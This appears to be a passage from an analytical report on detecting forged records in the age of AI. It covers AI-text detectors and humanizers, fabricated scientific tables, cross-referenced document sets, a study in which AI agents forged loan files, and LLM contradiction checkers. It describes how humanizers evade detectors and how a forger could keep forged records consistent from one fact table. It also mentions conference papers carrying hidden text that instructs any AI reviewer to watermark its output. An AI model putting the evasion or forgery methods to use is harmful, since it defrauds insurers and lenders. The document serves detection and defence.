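Pangram caught 97% of the machine-written reviews with no false positives, which implies a d of roughly 0.97 for these reviews. Language models evidently don't write like human reviewers unless somebody tries to disguise the text. The zero may slightly understate Pangram's usual false positive rate, since its developers could have trained it on some of the old reviews used in the test.

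A humanizer is a service that rewrites AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. The last row of the table shows the detection rates after one commercial humanizer rewrote the reviews. Pangram labelled another 48.2% of the humanized reviews "mixed", so it flagged at least some AI involvement in nearly 93% of them. GPTZero labelled more of them "AI" than Pangram did, but it also gave that label to 65.6% of the reviews that people had written, AI had polished and the humanizer had then rewritten.

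Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found a much larger effect from the same humanizer. They had a language model rewrite 642 published abstracts, or write new ones from the articles. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written, but they missed at least 96% of the AI versions after those were humanized. The two studies used different versions of Pangram and different language models, and abstracts are shorter than reviews. An insurer can't tell from these results whether its detector would catch most humanized statements or hardly any.

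The studies also differ on light editing. Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human, and the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and counted only a definite "AI" label. If they had counted "mixed" too, Pangram would have flagged about 25% of the polished reviews and GPTZero about 90%.

Paraphrasing can cause detectors to miss machine-written text and to flag human-written text. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, cites a test in which trained classifiers lost 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested paraphrased human text. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human documents, the detector Binoculars flagged 14% of them after paraphrasing, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged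 20%.

Likelihood tests seem to perform especially badly on text from newer models. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had 2026 models rewrite US federal agency texts in a stereotypically machine-like style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT scored AUROCs below 0.4 on these rewrites, worse than guessing. A general-purpose decision model called Jev did better on a larger set of federal texts, detecting 57% of humanized versions at a 5% false-positive rate.

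Wang and colleagues also checked whether humanizers preserve facts. Ten of the 11 commercial services they examined changed or dropped at least one number or name in 20% or more of the relevant documents. The sample was small, at 20 documents per service, but these errors could help expose a forged record. If a humanizer changed the date in the van owner's statement from 14 to 15 March, a cross-record check could catch the conflict with his invoice. This would mostly catch careless forgers, though, because a careful one can proofread, and a free humanizer in the same study kept at least 97% of numbers and names.

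### Invented numbers in scientific tables

In many scientific papers, the main evidence is in the tables. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, try to detect fabricated tables by analysing the words and numbers separately. They reason that a language model can easily imitate the method names and column headings of a results table, but has more trouble inventing numbers that look like they came from a real experiment.

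Their program makes two copies of each table, one with the numbers hidden and one with only the digits. A separate language model, which had no part in writing the paper, calculates the perplexity of each copy. The main measure is based on

mismatch = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the words.

A large mismatch means the numbers are unusual but the frame around them looks ordinary. Because both figures come from the same table, comparing them reduces the effect of an unfamiliar topic or layout. The program also looks for patterns it can detect without a language model. The fabricated tables repeated values more often, ran in neater sequences and used fewer decimal places than the human ones. For each paper, the program takes the median of every measure across the paper's tables, and a trained classifier turns the medians into a score.

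To test the program, Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 recent papers on experiments in language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics, starting from the abstracts of real research. The fakes were hard to spot by eye. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 isolated tables scored an AUROC of only 0.66.

The program reached an AUROC of 0.987 on papers it had not seen in training. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, it caught 93.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the human papers. Huang and colleagues then tested it on 197 fakes from a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 203 more human papers. AUROC fell only to 0.883, but recall fell to 21.8%, or about 43 of the 197 fakes. The program wrongly flagged about 11 of the human papers.

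Other results suggest why it transferred so badly. A simple classifier that used only the perplexity measures caught 37.4% of the GPT-4o fakes and 17.3% of the GPT-5.2 fakes. When Huang and colleagues added the other measures, it caught 85.6% of the GPT-4o fakes but only 6.1% of the GPT-5.2 fakes. Its false-positive rate also fell, which explains some of the drop on GPT-5.2, but many of the added measures probably picked up patterns specific to GPT-4o.

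More fundamentally, every fabricated table in the test came from a machine, and Huang and colleagues assumed the tables in the human papers were genuine. The test therefore doesn't show how the program would handle real results that AI had put into a table, or false results that a researcher had typed by hand. A forger who altered one table in an otherwise honest paper might also escape detection, because one table would have little effect on the median. Huang and colleagues recommend using the program to choose papers to examine by hand, not as proof of misconduct.

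Some older tests check the published numbers themselves, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced them. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, for example, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.48 is impossible. This check works only on certain kinds of data.

### Why authorship is a poor guide to truth

Machine-written records can be true, like the replacement receipts, and people can invent records by hand. AI drafting is common now. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) estimate in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* that AI had substantially modified 26.65% of reviews at the latest edition of a major machine learning conference. Saha and colleagues cite data showing that nearly two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT involve changing text the user supplied.

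The value of a correct verdict that AI wrote a record depends on how many honest people use AI. The verdict multiplies the odds that the record is forged by the share of forgers who use AI, divided by the share of honest people who do. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of accident statements are false and that 80% of the people who write the false ones use AI.

| Honest claimants who use AI | Chance that a machine-written statement is false |
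|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 60% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 1.8% |

When few honest claimants use AI, machine authorship is a strong warning of forgery. When 60% of them use it, machine authorship barely changes the original 2% chance that a statement is forged. At 90%, it makes a statement slightly more likely to be true, because forgers then use AI less often than honest claimants do. A detector can lose most of its value as AI drafting spreads, even if it identifies authorship as accurately as before. Anyone who relies on its verdict alone will wrongly accuse more and more people.

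A technician might give her temperature readings to a language model and ask it to write the report. Her report would resemble the peer reviews that AI wrote from a person's main points, and Pangram labelled 92.6% of those as AI-written. An AI-written label on her report would be correct about the wording but wouldn't show whether the temperatures were real. Karr and colleagues similarly argue that a detector can find traces of AI in the wording of students' work but can't show whose ideas the work contains.

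### When machine authorship matters

Sometimes, though, an institution asks for a record because it wants a person's own observation or judgement. Jabarian and Imas mention student assignments and product reviews by real customers. A review from someone who never bought the product is false in an important way, even if everything it says about the product is correct.

Peer review is another example, since journals treat a review as evidence that an expert read the paper and formed an opinion. Sharma and colleagues found that the scores in wholly AI-generated reviews were so close together that they failed to separate good papers from bad. Reviews that people wrote with some help from AI had much less of this problem. An editor who learns that a review is entirely machine-written therefore has good reason to discount it. In 2026, the conference ICML made such reviews easier to catch by hiding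 text in the papers it sent to reviewers. The text instructed any AI system given the paper to put a covert watermark in the review.

An insurer wants a witness statement to come from someone who saw the accident. If nobody saw it and a language model invented the account, the statement is forged. But an honest driver may have given the model a few notes and asked it to write them up. The detector Pangram labelled 97.0% of wholly AI-written reviews as AI and 92.6% of those based on a person's points, so it would hardly distinguish the two cases. The insurer would learn more by asking the driver for the notes or questioning him about the accident.

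An institution could ban AI drafting, so that any trace of AI would break the rules. Saha and colleagues consider such a ban easier to enforce than a rule that allows polishing, because the checker doesn't have to work out how much the AI contributed. But Pangram classified about three quarters of the polished reviews as human. A ban would also burden claimants who rely on AI because they write poorly or in a second language.

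Detecting machine authorship can prove that measurements were forged, provided it shows that a language model made up the numbers themselves. *TAB-AUDIT* looks for this kind of evidence, but its recall of 21.8% on GPT-5.2 is too low to deter a forger who faces no real penalty. Authorship detection can't help with an AI system's log, which is machine-written whether or not the system ran the tests.

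## Is a large set of records that refer to one another still hard to forge?

Suppose the insurer suspects the garage itself, which has billed it for dozens of repairs in a year. It asks for the paperwork and receives 200 documents, including invoices, job sheets, parts orders, delivery notes, timesheets and bank statements. Any one invoice may look fine. But if the garage fitted a new bumper on 14 March, it should also have an order for the bumper, a delivery note from before that date, a timesheet showing who did the work and a bank statement showing the payment to the supplier. If the repair never happened, somebody had to invent all of these and make them consistent with one another.

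A large set of records that refer to one another is still hard to forge one document at a time. It is much easier to forge by drawing up a table of invented facts and having software copy them into every document, or by changing a few details in a genuine set. In a small test with forged loan applications, AI agents left contradictions between documents, but experienced reviewers missed most of them.

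### Why one lie needs others

Historians have long relied on the difficulty of keeping a false story consistent. In *Apologie pour l'histoire ou Métier d'historien*, the French medievalist Marc Bloch (1949) imagines a lost civilisation from which only one object survives. Nobody could date the object or tell whether it was authentic, because there would be nothing to compare it to. Historians therefore check a document against others from the same series or period.

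One of his examples comes from the memoirs of Marbot, an officer in Napoleon's army. Marbot claims that one night in May 1809 he crossed the flooded Danube in a boat and captured some Austrian soldiers on the far bank. According to the armies' own records, which Marbot couldn't change, the Austrian corps was still on the other side of the river from the camps he describes. Napoleon's letters indicate that the flood hadn't started. When Marbot applied for promotion less than two months later, he didn't mention the exploit.

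A forger who can keep adding records can answer objections with new forgeries. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Michel Chasles showed the French Academy of Sciences letters supposedly by Pascal, which he had bought from a dealer, Vrain-Lucas, and which indicated that Pascal had discovered universal gravitation before Newton. An English scholar objected that the letters relied on astronomical measurements made many years after Pascal's death. Vrain-Lucas then forged letters in which Galileo gave Pascal the figures. The scholar noticed that in one of them, dated 1641, Galileo complained that writing tired his eyes, although he had been completely blind since 1637. Chasles soon produced another letter, dated December 1641, in which an Italian scholar told Pascal that Galileo had only just lost his sight. Bloch concludes that a lie almost always requires further lies to support it,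 which is why so many famous forgeries come in clusters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about rationality and AI, makes a more general version of the argument in the blog post *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Every event leaves traces in other things, and liars often fail to imagine all the facts they would have to change. A man who falsely claims to have been on a business trip has to explain what it was about. If he says he was negotiating with a major client, the listener may want to ring the man's boss to thank him, and the man then has to explain why his boss isn't available.

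Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every lie is discovered. Some of his readers thought he still exaggerated how hard it is to lie well, and one pointed out that most people never bother to check. His own example, that a geologist might catch someone who lied about which beach a pebble came from, supports them. In a later post, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he reports a geologist's reply that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert couldn't tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. A contradiction is useful only to a checker who knows enough to recognise it, as the English scholar had to know when Galileo went blind.

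### Two hundred documents and five hundred cross-references

The argument is strongest for large sets, because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of documents. A set of n documents contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Ten documents form 45 pairs, but 200 form 19,900. In principle, every new document has to agree with all the earlier ones, so doubling the size of the set roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

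Most pairs of documents are unrelated, though. A timesheet from January is unlikely to conflict with a parts order from June. A more realistic count includes only cross-references, meaning statements in one document that have to agree with statements in another. Suppose the garage's 200 documents contain 500 cross-references, and a forger has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. On average, the set will contain 500 × 0.01 = 5 errors. The chance that it contains none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

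Suppose the checker notices any given error with probability d. If p is the chance that the forger gets a cross-reference wrong, each one gives the checker an error to find with probability pd. Over m cross-references, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − pd)ᵐ.

A careless checker who notices 10% of errors finds at least one error in 39% of forged sets (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A careful checker who notices 90% finds at least one in 99% of them. With only three cross-references, as in a simple claim with a few attachments, the careful checker would find an error 2.7% of the time.

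These figures affect how large a penalty is needed to deter forgery. Suppose forging costs next to nothing and finding one error is enough to catch the forger. Under the cost model, the penalty then needs to be only about 1% of the forger's potential gain with the careful checker, but about one and a half times the gain with the careless one.

The forger's error rate matters just as much as the checker's skill, as the following table shows for a set with 500 cross-references.

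| Chance of an error in each cross-reference | Chance of a flawless set | Found by a checker who notices 10% of errors | Found by a checker who notices 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 5% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.5% | 4% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on mpd, the number of errors the checker can expect to notice. A forger who makes mistakes a tenth as often therefore cancels the advantage of having ten times as many cross-references.

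The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which favors the checker. Suppose the 500 cross-references fall into 50 groups of ten, and each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The forger still makes five errors on average, but the chance of a set with no errors rises from 0.7% to about 60%. Errors are grouped like this when many documents repeat a fact from the same source.

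### Writing every document from one table

A forger can keep the records consistent by generating them all from one source. The garage's owner could list the date, job number, registration plate, parts, prices, hours and mechanic for each invented repair in a spreadsheet. A program could then copy these details into every document that needs them. The invoice and the timesheet would always show the same date because both take it from the same cell. Ordinary accounting software keeps an honest garage's paperwork consistent in much the same way.

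A forger can make 200 documents consistent by making each one agree with a single table, without comparing all 19,900 pairs. The number of pairs grows rapidly as documents are added, which gives the checker more places to look, but the forger's work doesn't grow at the same rate. This objection largely succeeds for dates, amounts and reference numbers.

One reply is that the table contains only the facts the forger thought to include. If a language model writes the notes on job sheets and the emails from customers, it will add details of its own to make them realistic. It might have a customer complain in April that the new bumper still hasn't arrived, although the invoice shows that the garage fitted it on 14 March. The table prevents this only if it contains the delivery date and the model uses that date.

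The table can also contain mistakes that get copied into the documents. For example, it might show that the garage fitted 40 bumpers but bought only 25, or that one mechanic worked 19 hours in a day. The documents would still agree about each repair, so a checker who compared them in pairs would find nothing. The checker would have to add up the bumpers or the hours across the whole set. But software can do this as easily for the forger as for the insurer, so the forger may find the mistake before he sends anything.

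Bloch suggests a more fundamental reply, that a consistent set of records deserves more belief if the records are independent. Two of Marbot's contemporaries also described his crossing of the Danube, but one was a friend who had probably heard the story from him and the other copied the friend, so historians still have only Marbot's word for it. If three researchers work out the history of prices from different account books and get similar curves, their agreement is good evidence, because different books are unlikely to contain the same mistakes. Three weighings on equally faulty scales also agree, but on the wrong weight. All 200 documents come from the garage, and if one person could have written them from a single table, their agreement adds little support to what the garage claims.

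Too much agreement can even be suspicious. If two people describe the battle of Waterloo in the same words, Bloch argues, at least one must have copied. He also cites a historian's observation that, in the medieval trial of the Templars, prisoners from different houses confessed to the same crimes when the same inquisitor questioned them, while prisoners from one house gave conflicting confessions to different inquisitors. The obvious explanation is that the inquisitors dictated the answers. An insurer could likewise look for customers' letters that share unusual phrases or always mention the same details in the same order. This may catch a forger who used one prompt for every letter, but he could instead ask the model to write as a different person each time.

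### Contradictions in long machine-written stories

Researchers have mainly used fiction to study how often language models contradict themselves. A novel resembles a set of records in that later chapters have to agree with the names, dates and places in earlier ones.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model then searched the stories for contradictions and quoted the conflicting passages. The most consistent model, GPT-5, averaged 0.09 reported contradictions per story, so the checking model found none in at least 91% of its stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37. The rate per 10,000 words ranged from 0.11 for GPT-5 to 3.4 or more for the weakest models. The true rates are probably higher, since the checking model missed nearly half of the errors the researchers planted in a separate test.

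The most common problems were conflicting factual details and impossible timelines, which also matter most in business records. Passages that gave conflicting dates were on average about 30% of the story apart, and passages that conflicted about geography were similarly far apart. If contradictions in record sets are spaced the same way, an insurer who compares each document only with the next one will miss many of them.

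Wan and Chen (2026) tested something close to the forger's table in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. Their program, NSTAgent, first has a language model write a fixed outline. Before each chapter, the model receives the outline and a structured list of facts, which records where each character is, what they own and what they know, along with past events that may matter later and unresolved plot threads. The model doesn't automatically see the earlier chapters, but it can search them, reread them and correct mistakes. After finishing a chapter, it updates the list. A forger could adapt the list by replacing characters with vehicles and unresolved plot threads with unpaid invoices.

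The next table shows the number of contradictions that a judging model reported per 10,000 words in stories of about that length.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story in one go | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Outline and a running summary | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Outline and a list of facts (NSTAgent) | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Network of linked facts (DOME) | 16.8 | 11.4 |

The list of facts reduced contradictions by about 30% for DeepSeek. For GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary summary worked slightly better. DOME, an older system that extracts facts from each chapter and retrieves them later, did worse than writing the story in one go. Keeping structured notes isn't enough if the model doesn't get the right ones at the right time. A summary can lose or change a detail before a later chapter uses it, because the model rewrites the whole summary after each chapter.

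This is only limited evidence about forgers. NSTAgent's model writes free prose and decides which facts to record, whereas a forger's program can insert an invoice number directly, so the remaining contradictions are better evidence about forged emails and job notes than about the dates and amounts on a forged invoice. Some of them are also shifts in tone or style that an insurer would ignore.

Wan and Chen argue that the difficulty of staying consistent grows faster than the text, because every new passage has to agree with everything before it. With the list of facts, however, the rate of contradictions didn't rise noticeably between 10,000 and 100,000 words. The list also stayed short, with about a dozen characters and fewer than ten unkept promises even at 100,000 words. Another story-writing system, *ConWriter* (2026), checks and repairs the text as it goes. Its developers also found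 that longer stories don't necessarily have a higher rate of errors, but they caution that the same few mistakes make a lower rate in a longer story.

Even at a steady error rate, a longer text contains more mistakes. If the chance of writing 10,000 words without a contradiction is 60%, the chance for 20,000 words is about 36%, and for 100,000 words it is less than 1%. So the consistency argument doesn't depend on errors becoming more frequent as the set grows, although it would be stronger if they did.

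The number of errors a forger's model would make in practice is harder to estimate. If the garage's 200 documents average 250 words each, the set has 50,000 words. At the rate Li and colleagues measured for GPT-5, it would contain about 0.6 contradictions on average, with a better than even chance of none. At the rate Wan and Chen measured with the list of facts, it would contain more than 30. The five errors in the worked example fall between these figures.

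Differences between the writing models probably don't explain much of this gap. Wan and Chen used the same counting method as Li and colleagues and found 6.2 contradictions per 10,000 words when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in one go, whereas Li and colleagues found 0.54 for an older DeepSeek model. A newer model is unlikely to be eleven times worse, so Wan and Chen probably used different prompts or a more thorough judge. Judges also miss more contradictions in long texts. When one read whole stories, the rate it reported fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by roughly 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. Wan and Chen corrected for this by having the judge count only the contradictions that surfaced in about the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

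Software can already produce realistic single documents in bulk. Lamott, Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *DocDjinn*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write documents based on real examples and used other software to add handwriting, stamps and logos. They released more than 140,000 samples for training programs that read documents. Their program checked each document separately, for example by making sure answers to questions about it appeared in its text. They evaluated whether the documents were realistic and useful for training, but not whether two documents about the same event agreed. A forger could use similar software to make 200 convincing documents, but he would still have to supply facts that agreed across them.

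### Changing a genuine set

A forger can change a few details in a genuine archive instead of inventing a whole one. The thousands of true statements he leaves alone already agree with one another. Bloch considers this kind of deception, such as inserting false passages into authentic charters, more insidious than outright invention.

In the worked example, altering one invoice might affect six of the 500 cross-references. If the forger has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, even the checker who notices 90% of errors has only a 5% chance of finding an error. The other 494 don't help the checker, because they were true to begin with.

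Changing one detail in a record can require many other changes. If a loan applicant increases one deposit on a bank statement, he must also change every later balance on the page and the opening balance for the next month. His payslip, tax form and employer's letter may have to change too. A forger can often choose a detail that affects little else, such as the description of a repair, but the details that bring in the most money tend to appear in several places.

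In their loan study of October 2026, Ren and colleagues tested how well experienced people detect this kind of forgery. They started with 47 genuine PDFs issued to one of the researchers, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI coding agents then used a PDF editor to replace the holder's name, address and identification numbers with those of three fictitious applicants. The agents didn't alter any amounts, dates or balances, and the editor preserved the original fonts and layout. The agents produced 134 forged files, in packages of 47, 42 and 45.

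The agents didn't replace the numbers consistently. Some statements had one account number in the summary and a different one in the details, and some applicants had different taxpayer numbers on different forms. Ren and colleagues knew about these mismatches and left them in.

Three freelancers with experience as underwriters or loan processors reviewed one package each. They knew the work was for research, but nobody told them the files were forgeries. In 132 judgements, they marked 115 files as clear and 15 as suspicious, and asked for more information about two. Ren and colleagues compared their reasons with the original documents. In 14 cases, the reviewer had noticed something the editing had caused.

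| Mismatched identifiers | Files judged | Files where the reviewer noticed a sign of the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 objections involved identifiers. Nine were to account numbers that conflicted within a single file, which a reviewer can notice without comparing files. Three were to taxpayer numbers that differed between files, and two were to letters whose account number no longer matched a brokerage statement. Nobody reported that the account numbers on the payslips disagreed with those on the bank statements. The other three suspicious files contained a large transfer, an account with no money in it and tax amounts of less than a dollar, all of which were genuine.

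The consistency argument depends on conflicts between files, and the reviewers were slightly worse at finding these than the careless checker in the worked example. A package of 47 files has 1,081 pairs. The freelancers received $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows about one to four minutes per file, hardly enough to compare each one with the others.

A lender decides on the whole application, however, and one sound objection may be enough to stop it. Each package had about 26 files that conflicted only with other files. If the reviewers had an independent 6% chance of noticing the problem in each of those files, they would have found at least one problem in about 82% of packages. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer who never compares taxpayer numbers will miss that mismatch everywhere. Ren and colleagues combined the three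 reviewers' answers instead of comparing them, so their totals don't show how many packages a lender would have stopped.

Three reviewers are far too few to estimate how well the profession would do. The packages contained no genuine files, so the test can't measure how often the reviewers would have objected to an honest applicant. Most of the 31 files without a mismatch were credit card statements, which the reviewers might have questioned less often with or without a mismatch. One reviewer reported labelling mistakes and later changed 18 files from suspicious to clear, more than the total number of successful detections in the corrected results. This study, too, comes from Scam AI, which has a commercial interest in such results.

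The agents could have removed all the clues that the reviewers found by using one replacement for each identifier throughout a package, which takes only a short table of old and new numbers. Ren and colleagues point out that they didn't test a package like that, and that reviewers might have found other evidence or contacted the issuers.

These packages of 42 to 47 files are also the largest forged sets in any of the studies discussed here. None of the studies measured how well AI can forge a set of hundreds of documents. They also didn't test invented company archives or patient histories, which would be closer to the garage's 200 documents than stories or loan applications are.

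### Real archives contain mistakes

The garage may be honest even if the insurer finds a contradiction in its records. Bloch notes that genuine royal charters often give a false place or date. A charter may name a certain town as the place where the king issued it, while his travel accounts show that he was several leagues away that day. Bloch himself once backdated his signature on an official report because his superiors ordered him to.

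Genuine records can also look suspiciously alike. Bloch cites two Catholic saints, John Colombini and Ignatius of Loyola, who lived two centuries apart. Both took up the religious life after reading about earlier saints. Colombini founded the Jesuates, and Ignatius founded the Jesuits. Both men died in Italy on 31 July, and popes named Clement dissolved both orders. A checker might easily assume that a clerk had entered one man twice.

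The value of a contradiction therefore depends on how many an honest set contains. Suppose that genuine sets the size of the garage's have 2.5 errors on average, that sets forged one document at a time have five, and that the checker finds them all. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding exactly k of them in a set that averages λ is approximately

λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

A forged set is then only 2.6 times as likely as a genuine one to contain five contradictions. If 2% of all sets are forgeries, a set with five contradictions still has about a 95% chance of being genuine.

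If a forger works from a table and makes only 0.05 errors on average, his set has a 95% chance of containing no errors, compared with 8% for a genuine set. In this example, finding no errors is much stronger evidence of forgery than finding five contradictions. It multiplies the odds of forgery by about 12, raising the probability from 2% to 19%.

This works only if honest records usually contain errors. If half of all honest garages use accounting software that produces as few errors as the forger's table, a flawless set raises the probability of forgery from 2% to less than 4%, and nearly all the garages the insurer investigates for flawless records will be honest. A forger can also add a few mistakes on purpose, such as swapping two digits in a part number.

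But convincing mistakes take some thought. When a real garage charges the wrong amount, the customer may complain, and the garage may send a corrected invoice and a refund. A forger who wants his mistakes to look natural has to invent these too, which creates more cross-references. He also has to decide whom each mistake favours. Bloch trusts averages from large collections of old prices partly because honest errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction. If an honest error is equally likely to help or hurt the garage, the chance that five errors all help it is about 3%.

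The insurer can also ask the garage to explain a contradiction. An honest owner may remember the job or find the missing credit note. A forger has to produce another record that fits everything he has already submitted, as Vrain-Lucas did each time the English scholar raised an objection. Vrain-Lucas had to write each letter by hand and make it pass for an old document, whereas a language model with the garage's table of facts could draft a credit note in seconds.

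## How well do language models find contradictions across many records?

The insurer can have a language model compare the garage's 200 documents, a tedious job that the people reviewing the forged loan applications mostly failed to do. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models were fairly good at recognising a conflict between two passages placed side by side, but much worse at finding the conflicting passages in longer texts. They also did poorly on several tests of contradictions that nobody had planted. Checking for contradictions also can't expose a false account that contains none.

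### From a pile of documents to a list of conflicts

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that looks for statements in Wikipedia that contradict each other. An insurer could apply the same steps to the garage's records.

First, a language model splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that make sense on their own. "Fitted new bumper, 14 March" on a job sheet becomes "The garage fitted a new bumper to this particular van on 14 March". Later steps need the added details to identify which job the note describes.

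CLAIRE then retrieves passages that might be relevant to the fact. Software has already converted every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar lists. A search returns the closest matches, and a language model sorts them by relevance. For the bumper, the matches might include the parts order, the delivery note and the mechanic's timesheet.

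Next, the model compares the fact with these passages. If something is unclear, it can search again, look up how to distinguish two people with the same name, or get a short explanation of a technical term. A delivery note dated 20 March would conflict with a bumper fitted on 14 March, unless the note was for another van.

Finally, CLAIRE gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1 and shows a person the conflicting passages with an explanation. Semnani and colleagues let that person decide because the models they tried weren't accurate enough to decide alone.

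### What retrieval saves and what it misses

A checker could skip retrieval and compare every statement with every other. If the 200 documents contain ten statements each, there are 2,000 statements and 1,999,000 pairs. If each comparison costs a tenth of a cent, comparing every pair would cost about $2,000. Comparing each statement with only the five passages most likely to contradict it would take 10,000 comparisons and cost $10. Doubling the number of documents would roughly quadruple the cost of comparing every pair but only double the cost of using retrieval. Semnani and colleagues' estimates suggest that English Wikipedia contains more than two billion facts, which is too many for anyone to compare every pair.

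*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) saves more money by using the expensive model last. Its program pairs each sentence in a legal document with up to five similar ones. A small, cheap model then classifies each pair as agreeing, conflicting or neutral. GPT-4o examines only the pairs that the small model labels as conflicting or classifies with low confidence. The program weights the two models' verdicts by confidence. Since each verdict is a yes or a no, the program ends up using the more confident model's verdict whenever they disagree.

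A model that relies on retrieval can't notice a conflict with a passage the search didn't return. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, measured how often this happens using pairs of texts on the same subject, such as two news reports of an accident or two reviews of a paper. For each sentence, they searched the other text for the most similar sentences. The conflicting sentence was the top result only 37% of the time and in the top five 80% of the time. Sentences that agreed were easier to retrieve, at 63% and 92%. In the garage's records, a search based on a job sheet may rank the invoice that repeats it above the delivery note that contradicts it, because the delivery note uses different words.

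The chance d that a checker notices a given error is therefore the product of two probabilities. If the search returns 80% of the conflicting passages and the model recognises 90% of the conflicts it sees, then

d = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

A better language model can't raise d above 0.80 unless the search improves too.

Semnani and colleagues report that their experiments cost no more than $4,000 in total. If that includes screening 89,300 facts to build a test set, the average was less than five cents per fact. At that rate, checking the garage's 2,000 statements would cost at most about $90, which is little compared with a year of repair bills.

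### How accurate is CLAIRE?

The test set, WikiCollide, contains 955 facts from a November 2024 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators examined the evidence that CLAIRE had gathered on each fact and judged that 331 of the facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia. Nobody had planted these contradictions. More than half were conflicting numbers, and many of those differed by one, such as dates a year apart.

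CLAIRE, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, classified 69.3% of the facts in the test half correctly and reached an AUROC of 0.751. Labeling every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%. A simpler program that searched once and called the model once scored 69.0%, so CLAIRE's extra steps added little accuracy. The test was probably harder than checking ordinary facts, though, because the researchers had already removed facts for which a quick search found no contradiction.

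The choice of model can affect how well a system ranks possible contradictions, even when accuracy barely changes. On the other half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE was about as accurate with o3-mini, a slightly newer reasoning model, as with GPT-4o. But its AUROC was only 0.681 with o3-mini, compared with 0.809 with GPT-4o, because o3-mini gave most facts a score close to 0 or 1. An insurer with time to investigate only 20 conflicts needs scores that show which ones to look at first.

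CLAIRE did better as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. On average, they found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. The editors particularly valued help with contradictions between articles.

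### Honest collections contradict themselves

Semnani and colleagues also ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them conflicted with another statement. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, since CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

Like the wrong dates in genuine royal charters, most of these conflicts probably have innocent causes. An article may be out of date, or an editor may not know what another article says.

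The other 21 flags weren't confirmed contradictions. CLAIRE often confused people or things with the same name, treated a rounded figure as conflicting with an exact one, or compared facts from different periods. In the garage's records, it might make similar mistakes with two customers called Smith, prices with and without tax, or a labour rate that rose in April.

The 3.3% figure doesn't apply directly to a garage's records, because each fact in Wikipedia has billions of others to conflict with. A scientific paper is closer in size to a set of business records. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers had pointed out at least one mismatch between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Such mismatches often come from copying mistakes or results the researchers forgot to update.

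If 2% of papers are forged, and all forged papers and 17% of honest ones contain a mismatch, then only about 11% of the papers with a mismatch are forged. The share could be even lower, because a careful forger may leave no mismatch.

### Planted contradictions and natural ones

Researchers often plant contradictions in documents so they know where the contradictions are. Mantravadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company and insert statements that conflicted over dates, procedures, policies and other details. The table gives the results as counts calculated from the published percentages.

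| Checker | Within a document (38 contradictions) | Between documents (51 contradictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 31 found, 52 false alarms | 34 found, 178 false alarms |
| GPT-4o alone | 29 found, 10 false alarms | 45 found, 96 false alarms |
| Both combined | 34 found, 4 false alarms | 39 found, 20 false alarms |

The combined program had an F1 score of 89.5% for contradictions within documents but only 70.9% for those between documents. GPT-4o alone found six more of the contradictions between documents but raised 76 more false alarms. The recall figures may be too high, because the test included only the planted contradictions and pairs that at least one of the three checkers had flagged, so an accidental contradiction that all three missed didn't count against them. In a separate evaluation, people who read the documents noticed contradictions in only 43% of cases.

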